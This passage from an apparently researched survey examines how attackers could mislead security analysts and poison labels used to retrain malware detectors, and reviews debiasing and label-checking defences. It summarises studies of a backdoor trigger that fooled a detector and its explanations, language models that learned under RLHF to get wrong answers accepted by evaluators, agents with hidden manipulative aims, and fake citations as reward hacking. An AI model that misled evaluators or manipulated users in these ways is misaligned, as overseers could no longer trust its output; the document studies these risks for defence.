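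Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 70% or more is large. The students had even read a warning that the rules described correlations, not causes. Six other students could use an interactive tool to question the model, for instance about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. The study measured willingness to deploy a model, not the accuracy of labels or choices of features for a new one.

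*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) reports the experiment closest to security work, an attack on both an Android malware detector and its explanations. The researchers controlled the detector's training and used ten web addresses that were rare in the training data as a hidden trigger. Adding these addresses to a malicious app did not affect how the app worked, but it made the detector classify the app as benign. The explanation also changed, ranking the ten most common features of harmless apps as the most important. The researchers targeted ten features because an analyst can easily check that many.

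The detector classified every malicious test app with the trigger as benign, and on average 99.9% of the top features in its explanation were the ones the researchers had chosen. On apps without the trigger, the detector's F1 score barely changed, from 0.679 to 0.672. But its precision fell from 66% to 57%, so a team might have noticed more false alarms. In related experiments with images, an attack tailored to one explanation method generally did not fool the others, which suggests that comparing several methods could help.

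No analyst saw these explanations, and an attacker who controls a detector's training can corrupt it without an analyst's help. False explanations would matter more if a reviewer checked the detector's verdicts and the resulting labels were used to train another model that the attacker could not access. A reviewer who saw ten harmless reasons for a benign verdict might well confirm it.

An outsider may be able to manipulate explanations without access to the model's internal workings. In *eXIAA*, Pesce and Wei (2025) used only a model's predictions and explanations to alter images so that the explanations changed dramatically while the predictions stayed the same. Malware would be harder to alter in this way.

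Explanations can also help expose misleading features. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) describes adding padding to harmless network traffic until machine-learning detectors mistook it for attacks. SHAP showed that the padding had influenced the features behind the wrong verdicts. But the researchers had added the padding themselves, so they knew what to look for.

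*Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) proposes a check similar to Kaspersky's work on the Rich header. An expert takes each feature that an explanation tool ranks as important, finds it in the bytes of representative files and decides whether it reflects what the program does. Repeating this with different collections of files can reveal whether a detector regularly relies on irrelevant features. The check could expose a planted string or a copied header, but only if the explanation tool ranks it as important.

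## Experiments that set out to deceive experts and evaluators

The published accounts of Olympic Destroyer do not show how many investigators its forged clues misled, or what those investigators would have concluded without the clues. Researchers can measure this kind of effect by planting a misleading cue themselves and comparing people who see it with people who do not. In most security experiments of this kind, defenders plant cues to mislead attackers, rather than the other way round. Other researchers have used software to find out what misleads people. In one of their experiments, evaluators accepted or rejected a language model's answers, a task close to labelling.

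### Judging by resemblance

Several of the security experiments target representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. A website with a padlock icon and a company logo resembles a safe one, so people may trust it, although anyone can copy both. Psychologists usually class base-rate neglect (the base-rate fallacy) under representativeness. It means giving too little weight to how common something is.

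Suppose 90% of the attachments in a review queue are malicious, and an intruder's file has a layout three times as common among harmless attachments as among malicious ones. The layout lowers the odds that the file is malicious from 9:1 to 3:1, so it is still 75% likely to be malicious. An analyst who considers only the layout, and not the 90% base rate, will put that probability at 25% and probably call the file benign.

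In most alert queues, however, threats are rare. An analyst who neglects that fact will raise false alarms, which is no help to an intruder who wants to stay hidden. (The prevalence effect that Sawyer and Hancock tested works the other way, because people miss threats when threats are rare.)

### An old program on an up-to-date server

In *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*, Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2026) tested 33 skilled attackers, all men. They included professional red teamers, whom organisations hire to test their systems by attacking them. Participants earned $150 an hour. On average, they missed fewer than one of six questions on a test of security knowledge.

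In each of two one-hour sessions, participants started inside a simulated company network and had to steal source code and other data. They could reach two servers that both appeared to run recently updated Windows, and each had a flaw that let an intruder read its files. The flaw was in fairly recent software on one server and in a program that hardly anyone would run on such a machine on the other. The researchers reasoned that an attacker who thought about base rates would suspect the second server was a lure and ignore it.

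The odd server was present in both sessions. In the control session, it held about 100 irrelevant files. In the other session, the researchers added about 20 decoys that resembled the data participants were looking for.

Participants interacted with the odd server a median of 104 times with the decoys present and 40 times without them. They also took more of the irrelevant files, an average of 1.12 compared with 0.45. They spent about 50% more time on the server, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), and they did not steal a significantly smaller share of the real target files.

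This comparison reveals little about base-rate neglect, because the cue meant to exploit it was present both times. Only the decoys changed, and an attacker with perfect judgement might also spend longer on a server full of promising files. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but argue that the extra irrelevant files still point to a bias, since those files were equally plentiful in both sessions. However, participants' scores on an established questionnaire about base-rate neglect predicted neither how they behaved on the odd server nor how much the decoys affected them.

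A later survey raises a further doubt. Twenty-three participants estimated how many of 1,000 up-to-date Windows servers would run each program. In one of the scenario's two versions, the median estimate was 10 for the program meant to fit in and 50 for the one meant to look out of place.

### Planted log entries

In *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025) put their misleading cue in a log, the kind of evidence SOC analysts read every day. They ran capture-the-flag contests at security events in Bangkok and Turin, in which players hunt for a piece of text hidden on a target system. More than 70 people attempted each of two challenges.

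Both challenges involved a website with two pages, only one of which players could exploit. Players who got the cue saw a log in which the dead-end page accounted for 50% of the entries in the first challenge and 60% in the second, compared with 10% and 30% for the vulnerable page. The entries recorded unexplained errors and gave no real reason to prefer either page. The researchers wanted to exploit insensitivity to sample size, a form of representativeness in which people draw firm conclusions from very little data. Players without the cue had no log in the first challenge and a log of irrelevant messages in the second. Each player got the cue in only one of the two challenges.

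The cue did not significantly change which page players tried first in either challenge at either event. The researchers then looked at how long players stayed on each page and found two differences in the second challenge. In Bangkok, players with the cue spent an average of 31 seconds on the dead-end page, compared with 10 seconds for those without it (p = 0.016). In Turin, players with the cue spent 6 seconds on the vulnerable page, compared with 17 seconds for those without it (p = 0.008).

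The paper's abstract presents this as an effective defence, but the evidence is weak. The study allowed eight comparisons (two challenges, two events and two pages), and the simplest correction for that many would require a p-value below about 0.006. Only 16 people played the challenge in Bangkok, but the researchers timed each page visit separately, and the published p-value fits a calculation that treated dozens of visits as if each came from a different person. With 16 independent observations, the same test statistic would give a p-value of about 0.026. A further analysis that allowed for repeated visits found an effect of the cue, but also large, unexpected differences between the events and between the challenges. Hitaj and colleagues call their results slightly contradictory and say they need more data.

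The first result was that filling a log with mentions of one page did not significantly change where skilled readers looked first, which should discourage an intruder who can write to the log.

### Two days in a network full of traps

Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, tested their cues over a much longer period. They recruited 61 people who had passed a hacking test, and each spent two eight-hour days trying to steal data from a simulated small business with 38 computers. The first round (19 people) and third round (22 people) included planted cues, and the second (20 people) had none.

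The cues targeted five biases. The researchers targeted base-rate neglect with accounts whose names ended in "-adm", which seemed to have administrator rights but did not. They targeted loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, with a note that seemed to come from an earlier attacker. The note contained a password that might work at once and a slower, more reliable way in, and the researchers expected participants to see the slower route as a loss of time. A password-protected decoy file targeted the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with a failing effort because of what one has already put into it. Other cues included files with memorable names and a command the researchers had secretly redefined.

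Together, the cues seemed to work. In the round without them, participants sent 68% of their commands to the 13 computers on the route to the most valuable data, compared with 50% in the third round, which had cues (p = 0.003). (One sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses this result.) Participants without cues also got further, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495) and most participants never got past the second of 12 stages. On one computer that held several of the cues, participants set off more security alerts than the control group (p = 0.038).

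The effects of individual cues were harder to find. The fake administrator accounts did not lead participants to try more administrator accounts, and they did not change how soon participants sought higher privileges. The redefined command closed the participant's session, but participants did not log in noticeably more often afterwards. The password-protected file was associated with fewer alerts rather than more.

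An intruder who wants a specific wrong label has to cause a specific mistake. Beltz and colleagues controlled the entire network but could show only that a collection of traps slowed participants down. They also had to move several cues after the first round because participants rarely came across them.

It is also unclear how much of the delay came from bias. The control network had no neutral decoys, and a file that seems to contain passwords would tempt even an unbiased attacker. The rounds also took place months apart, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

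A companion paper by Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, describes the data and lists 20 people in the third round instead of 22. It also mentions a related study that tested 111 experts with classic bias tests adapted to realistic security problems. The study reproduced 81% of the biases known from earlier research, often with measurably worse performance. This is better evidence that security experts have ordinary human biases than that anyone can steer those biases on a live network.

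*Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (Hans, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) followed up on loss aversion using notes that attackers wrote during a two-day exercise in the same research programme. A language model read the notes and counted the techniques each person used to keep access to computers they had broken into. The average was about 14. Participants who described themselves as less willing to take risks tended to use more of these techniques (r = −0.43, p = 0.065). Two questionnaire measures closer to loss aversion showed no clear relationship, and the full statistical model was not significant.

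The study had no comparison group without cues, so it cannot show that any cue had an effect. Professional attackers normally try to keep their access, whether or not they are unusually afraid of loss. Hans and colleagues also report only 17 participants, although their statistics fit 19.

### Adversaries that learn what works

The designers of these cues started from known biases and guessed how attackers would react. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used software to search for what works. They used neural network models of how people make a series of choices to create artificial opponents that steered people towards a target behaviour. The opponents succeeded in all three tasks, which involved choosing between options, holding back a response and making decisions in a social setting.

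These were simple laboratory tasks. To build a similar model of a SOC's analysts, an attacker would need many examples of their decisions, and outsiders seldom see analysts' verdicts. An intruder may notice when the team cuts off a connection, but if the team doesn't react, the intruder may not know whether an analyst dismissed the alert or nobody opened it. An attacker could also try to learn when to act. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against people who make decisions with help from AI, introduces an attack that uses timing to exploit the sequence of a person's actions.

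Language models can also steer people through conversation. Sabour, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to talk to a neutral AI agent or to one with a hidden aim of manipulating them. In financial decisions, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative agent shifted towards a harmful option, compared with 36% in the neutral group. In emotional decisions, such as how to resolve a conflict, the figures were 42% and 13%. A third agent, which could draw on established psychological strategies, was no more effective than the one with only a manipulative goal. An attacker may therefore not need to know which bias a message exploits. However, participants were making personal choices, and a trusted adviser may influence those more than an intruder's file influences an analyst.

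### Training a model on human approval

A model can also learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If people tend to favour answers that sound confident, training may make the model sound more confident without making it more accurate.

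Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, now several generations old. In the reading task, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to check the model's argument for one of two possible answers to a question about a long passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

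| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, with chatbot users' general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, with two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

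The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, yet evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first reading test, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The programming task is the most relevant to security because the researchers first studied how evaluators checked programs. Evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest official tests. An attacker who knew an analyst's usual checks could adjust malware in much the same way. After training, the model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the official tests. Before this training, the model's attempt at the same problem had passed 58% but failed the first test its evaluator tried.

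On average, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they checked the wrong things.

### A failed replication

Later work considerably weakened the paper's main claim. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code had cut the reading passages very short. In about 87% of cases, the language model did not receive enough text to work out the right answer. The model that predicted human ratings did not see the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

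The replication team then repeated the reading experiment that used chatbot users' preferences. They restored the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages short again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its predicted ratings rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

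Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators. They still think training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but they expect the published effects to be considerably inflated.

Another version of their post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that many companies also have to shorten texts during training, and that they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended. Even if they withheld the passage deliberately, the 2024 paper should have mentioned it, because readers took the experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF.

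The flaw may make the experiment more relevant to security. The model could rarely find the right answer, so it could only raise its score by becoming more persuasive. An intruder is in a similar position, because a benign verdict on working malware is wrong and the intruder can only get one by misleading the analyst. The failed replication also doesn't change the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the training, whatever caused the model to write them.

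*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) extends this work by treating invented references as a similar problem. Evaluators must check the references to tell a well-sourced answer from one that only looks well sourced, but checking takes a lot of effort, and training on human preferences tends to skip it. A busy analyst faces the same problem when a log entry cites an approved maintenance request.

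In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped annotators' recorded preferences after they had made their choices. The annotators often failed to notice and accepted choices they had never made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. The usual measures of the model trained on these preferences did not reveal the corruption. An attacker would have to tamper with stored labels to do the same in a SOC, but the result suggests that analysts might not recognise that their labels had been changed.

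### Would analysts be misled in the same way?

The participants in the red-team experiments had much of the knowledge that analysts need. They could read logs, recognise unusual software and judge which accounts were likely to matter. They also had to work out what was happening on a network from incomplete traces, some of which an opponent had planted. Their expertise did not stop them from spending time on decoys, so there is little reason to assume that expertise would fully protect an analyst.

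But red teamers and analysts make different decisions. An attacker who finds a suspicious server can look inside and leave, often losing little. Even if the server is probably a trap, a small chance of finding the target may justify spending ten minutes on it, especially in an exercise where nobody risks prison. An analyst has to commit to a verdict, and often already has a reason to dismiss the alert. This could make analysts easier to mislead than red teamers, but the red-team results cannot show by how much.

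Wen and colleagues' evaluators made a decision much closer to an analyst's. They had a few minutes to accept or reject something that might have a hidden fault, and accepting a faulty program is the same kind of error as labelling malware benign. Their error rate on incorrect programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. If analysts' error rate rose by the same amount from the same starting point, and they judged ten similar malicious files separately, the chance of mislabelling most of the files would rise from about 4% to 33%. If the error rate rose by only half as much, the chance would be about 15%.

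Analysts have advantages that the evaluators lacked. They may know their organisation's systems well, and they can look up a file's history or ask a colleague. Most participants in these experiments worked alone with restricted tools. But analysts do not always use this help. The junior analysts Kersten and colleagues observed often relied on memory for an alert's history.

Attackers are also at a disadvantage to the experimenters. Wen and colleagues could score a model's output automatically and repeatedly, and trained the model until its output worked. Most intruders get few attempts and unclear feedback, and each failed attempt may alert the security team. Malware authors can practise more if they test files on the same products and public services that analysts consult, but those tests show how the tools react, not what the analyst will decide.

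## Making the analyst's judgement harder to steer

An attacker can plant misleading evidence, but the security team decides what analysts see first, when they commit to a verdict and who checks it. Warning people about bias seems to achieve little. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) cites a meta-analysis covering 8,474 participants, in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts despite instructions to ignore it. Most trials of other measures also took place outside security, with no adversary.

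### Withholding the background story

The surest way to stop a background story from affecting an analyst's verdict is to withhold the story from the analyst. This targets confirmation bias, and also anchoring if the story contains an earlier conclusion.

In their first experiment, Hamnett and Dror asked 58 forensic science students to compare drug test results with a cut-off of 0.63, below which a blood sample might contain opiates. Some students saw only the numbers, while others also read about the deaths. On the four clear cases, error rates were 6% to 12.5% without the stories and 15% to 19% with them. Errors rose even when the story pointed to the right answer, so the stories may have distracted students as well as biased them. The fifth result, 0.67, was just negative, but its story suggested a heroin user. With the story, 30% of students wrongly called the result positive, compared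 with 9% without it, or about eight students compared with three.

An examiner often needs some background information to do the job. Linear sequential unmasking gives the examiner information in a fixed order, starting with the evidence. For example, *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. An expanded version of the method puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. Dror's *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's laboratory moved towards such an approach partly because it had wrongly identified a fingerprint as Brandon Mayfield's. An official inquiry found circular reasoning in that identification.

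For an alert about a large night-time transfer, a SOC could proceed as follows:

1. The analyst sees the connection record and the program that sent the data, then records a provisional verdict and a level of confidence.
2. The system reveals the computer's role and the backup schedule. The analyst records any change of mind and the reason for it.
3. The system shows the risk score and colleagues' notes.
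4. The analyst gives a final verdict, and the system keeps all the earlier ones.

Oberlader and Verschuere tested with 308 people, most of whom had no experience of assessing offenders, whether the order of information affects judgement. Participants applied a standard risk scale to a fictitious sex offender, using his age and criminal record. The researchers then told them the correct result, a below-average risk of reoffending. Two groups also read details that the scale does not use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim, either before or after applying it. Finally, participants said how closely their own assessment would follow the scale.

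| What participants read | Applied the scale correctly | Departed from its result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the facts the scale needs | 81% | 48% |
| The extra details before applying the scale | 68% | 76% |
| The extra details after applying the scale | 77% | 72% |

Almost everyone who departed from the scale thought the man was more dangerous than it indicated. Delaying the details made little difference to these final assessments. It may have helped participants apply the scale in the first step, since those who had not yet read the details made fewer mistakes. Oberlader and Verschuere did not test that difference, and it could be partly due to chance.

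A second trial also found no protection. In *Blind to the Truth?*, 467 participants scored a victim's statement on four criteria and then judged its overall credibility. Background information did not affect the scores, but it strongly biased the final judgement, even when participants received it after scoring.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who favour sequential unmasking, objected that the method would exclude irrelevant details altogether, not just delay them. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that psychologists who assess offenders get little guidance on which information to consider, so they probably often use irrelevant details. Oberlader and Verschuere had also noted in *Bias is persistent* that these psychologists have to analyse the whole file. They agreed that future trials should use experts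 and test the method's other parts, such as documenting each change of mind. A SOC is freer than a court psychologist to exclude irrelevant details, because its software can hide a colleague's guess from the analyst.

Practical tools are further along than the evidence that they improve judgement. *A practical tool for information management*, by Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, provides a worksheet for casework. In *A Digital Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded Toolkit for Information Management In Forensic Psychology*, Stephens and Neal (2026) plan to give a digital version to about 600 licensed evaluators, but they will study how the evaluators use it, not whether it improves their judgements.

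The stored first verdict may be the most useful part of the procedure for retraining. If analysts change their verdicts on 12 similar alerts from suspicious to harmless after reading the same note, the team can examine that note before using the labels to retrain the model. However, the procedure adds time to every alert.

An attacker who knows the order in which analysts review evidence will forge whatever comes first. The forensic criteria for setting that order do not cover whether an attacker could have produced the evidence, so a SOC needs to add that criterion. Analysts should generally see records from the defender's own network sensors before a file's name, its signature or any text inside it.

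### Context that analysts need

Hiding context can also make verdicts worse. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a long-running argument that context helps forensic examiners reach more accurate decisions, but it endorses an analysis by Bill Thompson, who modelled examiners whose standard of proof drops after they read irrelevant information. Even a small drop could greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

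That analysis concerns irrelevant information, but much of the context in a SOC is relevant. Suppose that nine in ten night-time transfers are backups and the rest are intrusions, and that an analyst finds a clue four times as likely with an intruder as with a backup. The transfer is still 69% likely to be a backup (odds of 9:4). An analyst who knows nothing about past transfers and starts from even odds would put that probability at 20% and raise an alarm, and most such alarms would be false. The tool that Kersten and colleagues built showed analysts more of an alert's history rather than less.

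A reasonable compromise is to hide other people's conclusions at first but show the facts behind them. For example, the analyst would see that the backup server was scheduled to run at 02:00, which they can check, but would not initially see someone else's comment that an alert is "probably the backup again". This does not help if the intruder planted the facts, as with a decoy infection that seems to explain later alerts.

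### A verdict before the model's advice

A tool can limit automation bias by hiding its recommendation until the analyst has recorded a verdict. The analyst then sees the recommendation and may change the verdict, and the system stores both versions.

The two versions let a team measure the tool's influence. Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (advice − first rating)

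If an analyst first rates a file's risk at 70, sees the tool's score of 20 and settles on 50, the analyst has given the tool's score a weight of (50 − 70) / (20 − 70), or 0.4. If this weight is much higher for one kind of file than for others, the team knows that a misleading score would do the most damage there.

It is less clear that recording a verdict first protects the analyst. The pathologists in that experiment had first judged every image without the AI, yet in 7% of answers they abandoned a correct verdict for the AI's wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues cite rates of 6% to 11% from other medical fields. However, the pathologists had given their first answers at least two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's advice without judging the images first, so it cannot show whether judging first reduced the AI's influence.

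The team also has to decide whether to train on analysts' first verdicts or their final ones. First verdicts are independent of the model, which makes them better for testing it, but good advice makes final verdicts more accurate on average. One solution is to train on final verdicts but send a case to a second reviewer whenever the analyst changed the verdict from "malicious" to "benign" after seeing the model's advice.

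This arrangement takes time, and it is hard to combine with a queue sorted by risk, because an alert's position reveals its score. Committing to an answer can also affect later judgement. *Order effects and the evaluation bias in legal decision making* (2025) uses the term evaluation bias for biases that come from making a judgement rather than only observing information. An intruder could exploit this with a file that looks harmless at first glance, so that the analyst has already written "benign" when the tool correctly warns about it. Some participants in the experiments by Tariq and colleagues kept a wrong answer in this way.

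### Slowing the analyst down

Asking for a verdict first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its advice. Other versions impose a short wait or make the analyst open a particular log before closing an alert. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that such friction can change how much people rely on AI.

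Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran one of the best-known trials, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 participants and a nutrition task. Participants followed wrong advice less often with cognitive forcing than with explanations alone, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so analysts in a SOC that adopted such a tool might look for ways around it.

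At 12 alerts an hour, a 30-second pause on each takes 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A team could save time by pausing only when an analyst is about to accept a recommendation to mark an alert benign and a mistake could do serious damage. Agreeing with the tool has to take at least as much extra effort as disagreeing, or the tool will encourage the easy acceptance that Beck and colleagues found.

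An attacker can respond by flooding the queue, since every pause leaves less time for the remaining alerts. Analysts may also learn to satisfy a prompt without thinking. Some analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues tested repeated the alert's name as their explanation for a verdict, and a required text field would accept that answer.

### Comparing competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter confirmation bias. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and all the evidence, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits every explanation, then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour.

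In the backup example, the analyst would disregard encryption and the other two neutral clues instead of treating them as support for the backup explanation, and would treat the unfamiliar address as evidence against it.

The method has done less well in trials. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami's *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) compared 50 intelligence analysts, some who had just learned the method and others who used no set method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probability estimates were slightly more accurate. One possible weakness is that a mark of "inconsistent" does not record how strong the evidence is. A clue found in 2% of backups and one found in 20% may get the same mark, and the table has no obvious place to record that nine in ten such alerts are backups.

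Filling in the table takes too long for triage, so the method suits larger investigations. An attacker can also exploit the way it counts evidence by planting several easily faked clues against the true explanation. The makers of Olympic Destroyer left clues pointing to more than one group, and an analyst who counted each as independent evidence would have given them too much weight. Adding "someone planted this" as a hypothesis helps, because a copied Rich header is consistent with both the apparent author and a forger.

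### Planting tests in the queue

Airport security software regularly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. After the screener responds, or fails to, the software reveals that the weapon was a test. These tests keep threats from becoming so rare that screeners stop noticing them, and show how often each screener misses one.

A SOC can test its analysts by replaying recorded attacks, as Kersten and colleagues did in their study. If a queue of 1,000 alerts contains ten real threats, adding 40 tests increases the workload by 4% and raises the share of alerts that show an attack, real or replayed, from 1% to 4.8%. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) reports that brief periods with frequent targets and feedback helped volunteers searching pictures in a laboratory to keep finding targets once these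 became rare again. The study did not test analysts investigating alerts.

The tests have to look like ordinary work. Undark (2026) reports that firearm examiners who knew they were taking a test appeared to call more comparisons inconclusive. A small number of tests also gives only a rough estimate of one analyst's miss rate. If an analyst misses two out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

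In a retraining loop, the system must label each test with its known answer instead of the analyst's verdict, or exclude the test from the training data. Otherwise a test the analyst missed would poison the model. The system should also exclude tests from any statistics the model uses as features, such as how often analysts recently escalated each kind of alert.

Teams build tests from attacks they already know, so good results give little evidence of how well analysts would handle a new trick. An intruder who learns what the tests look like could even imitate one, hoping the analyst will mistake a real attack for another drill.

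### Letting analysts say "unsure"

Analysts who have to choose between malicious and benign will sometimes guess, and those guesses will look the same as confident verdicts in the training data. An "unsure" option lets the system leave the case out of training or pass it to someone else. This can keep doubtful verdicts from becoming labels, although it does not remove the analyst's bias.

A misleading story can also reduce doubt. In Hamnett and Dror's experiment, 21% of the students without a story were unsure about the result near the cut-off, compared with 11% of those who had read that the dead person seemed to be a heroin user. An attacker's cue may therefore work best on the borderline cases that an "unsure" option is meant for.

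*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses the model's uncertainty to flag doubtful alerts. In its simulation, which involved no human analysts, an alert goes to further investigation if its probability of being malicious is between 0.45 and 0.55, even when the usual threshold would close it. But the paper assumes that a missed attack is ten times as costly as a false alarm, which puts that threshold at 1 / (1 + 10), or about 0.09. Every alert in the uncertain range was already above the threshold, so the rule could never change a decision. It would do so only for a team with a threshold above 0.45.

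Analysts may overuse the "unsure" option if it protects them from blame. Firearm examiners, for example, can avoid risking an error on a test by answering "inconclusive", according to a 2025 paper quoted by Undark. Someone also has to deal with the unsure cases, so an attacker could overload the senior analysts by sending many ambiguous files. Even a single unsure verdict might help the attacker, because a model that gets no label for a new malware family does not learn to catch it.

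### Three reviewers and one misleading cue

A second or third opinion corrects many ordinary mistakes. Suppose that each of three reviewers is wrong 10% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

If an attacker's cue deceives every reviewer in 10% of cases, and the reviewers are as reliable as before in the rest, a single reviewer is wrong in 19% of cases (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). The majority is wrong in about 12.5% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.028).

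| Who decides | Wrong verdicts without the cue | Wrong verdicts with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 19% |
| Majority of three with the same evidence | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| Majority of five with the same evidence | 0.9% | 10.8% |
| Majority of three, one of whom has evidence without the cue | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| Majority of three, two of whom have evidence without the cue | 2.8% | 4.4% |

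Adding reviewers who see the same evidence cannot bring the error rate below 10%, because the cue misleads them all and the majority is always wrong on the attacker's files. Reviewers therefore need different evidence as well as separate votes. One might examine what the program did on the computer while another reads the network records, so that the attacker has to falsify both consistently.

One reviewer with different evidence can't change a majority vote when the other two are deceived, but can help if the team investigates every disagreement. A wrong verdict then goes unchallenged only when all three reviewers agree on it, which happens in about 1.1% of cases. However, the reviewers would disagree in a third of all cases, and few SOCs could handle that workload for every alert. They might manage it for a random sample of dismissed alerts, which senior analysts would otherwise rarely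 see.

The reviewers should not know one another's verdicts. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites research in which forensic scientists tended to abandon their own fingerprint matches after learning that an earlier evaluation had produced a false match. In a SOC, a second reviewer who reads the first reviewer's comment, "probably the backup again", is no longer independent, even if their own vote is secret.

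### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, explicitly addresses automation bias among people overseeing high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply such a system in a way that enables these people to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Those people must also be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

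These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

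The high-risk uses include recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. A tool that sorts a company's own security alerts probably often falls outside this category, so for most SOCs Article 14 is more a useful example than a legal obligation.

The AI Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, which is a modest standard for protecting analysts' judgement. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Awareness is also a weak defence. Heerma van Voss and colleagues found that risk analysts' opinions of their own bias were unrelated to their scores.

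Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker independently accepted 10% of false matches, both would accept only 1%. But if another 10% of false matches looked similar enough to fool everyone, both would accept about 11%. The article does not require the two checkers to use different evidence.

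## Limiting what a wrong label can do to the model

Even in a well-run SOC, attackers will sometimes deceive an analyst. The team can limit the damage by checking labels before training, restricting their influence during training, testing the new model before release, and removing bad labels after discovering an attack. Researchers have tested most of these measures against random mistakes or attacks on a model's overall accuracy, but errors aimed at a few chosen files are harder to contain.

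### Testing labels before accepting them

A system can check whether new training data makes the model worse before accepting them. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed a test of this kind in 2008, called reject on negative impact. For each new email, it works as follows:

1. The system draws 20 older emails to train a small spam filter and another 50 to test it.
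2. It trains the filter once with the new email and once without it.
3. It counts how many more test emails the filter gets wrong after training on the new one.
4. It repeats this with five random draws and rejects the new email if the average damage is too large.

The researchers first tried it on spam stuffed with dictionary words, which trains a filter to block legitimate mail. Each attack email made the filter misclassify an average of at least 6.8 more legitimate test emails, while no ordinary spam email added more than 4.4. A cut-off between those values caught every attack email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam emails.

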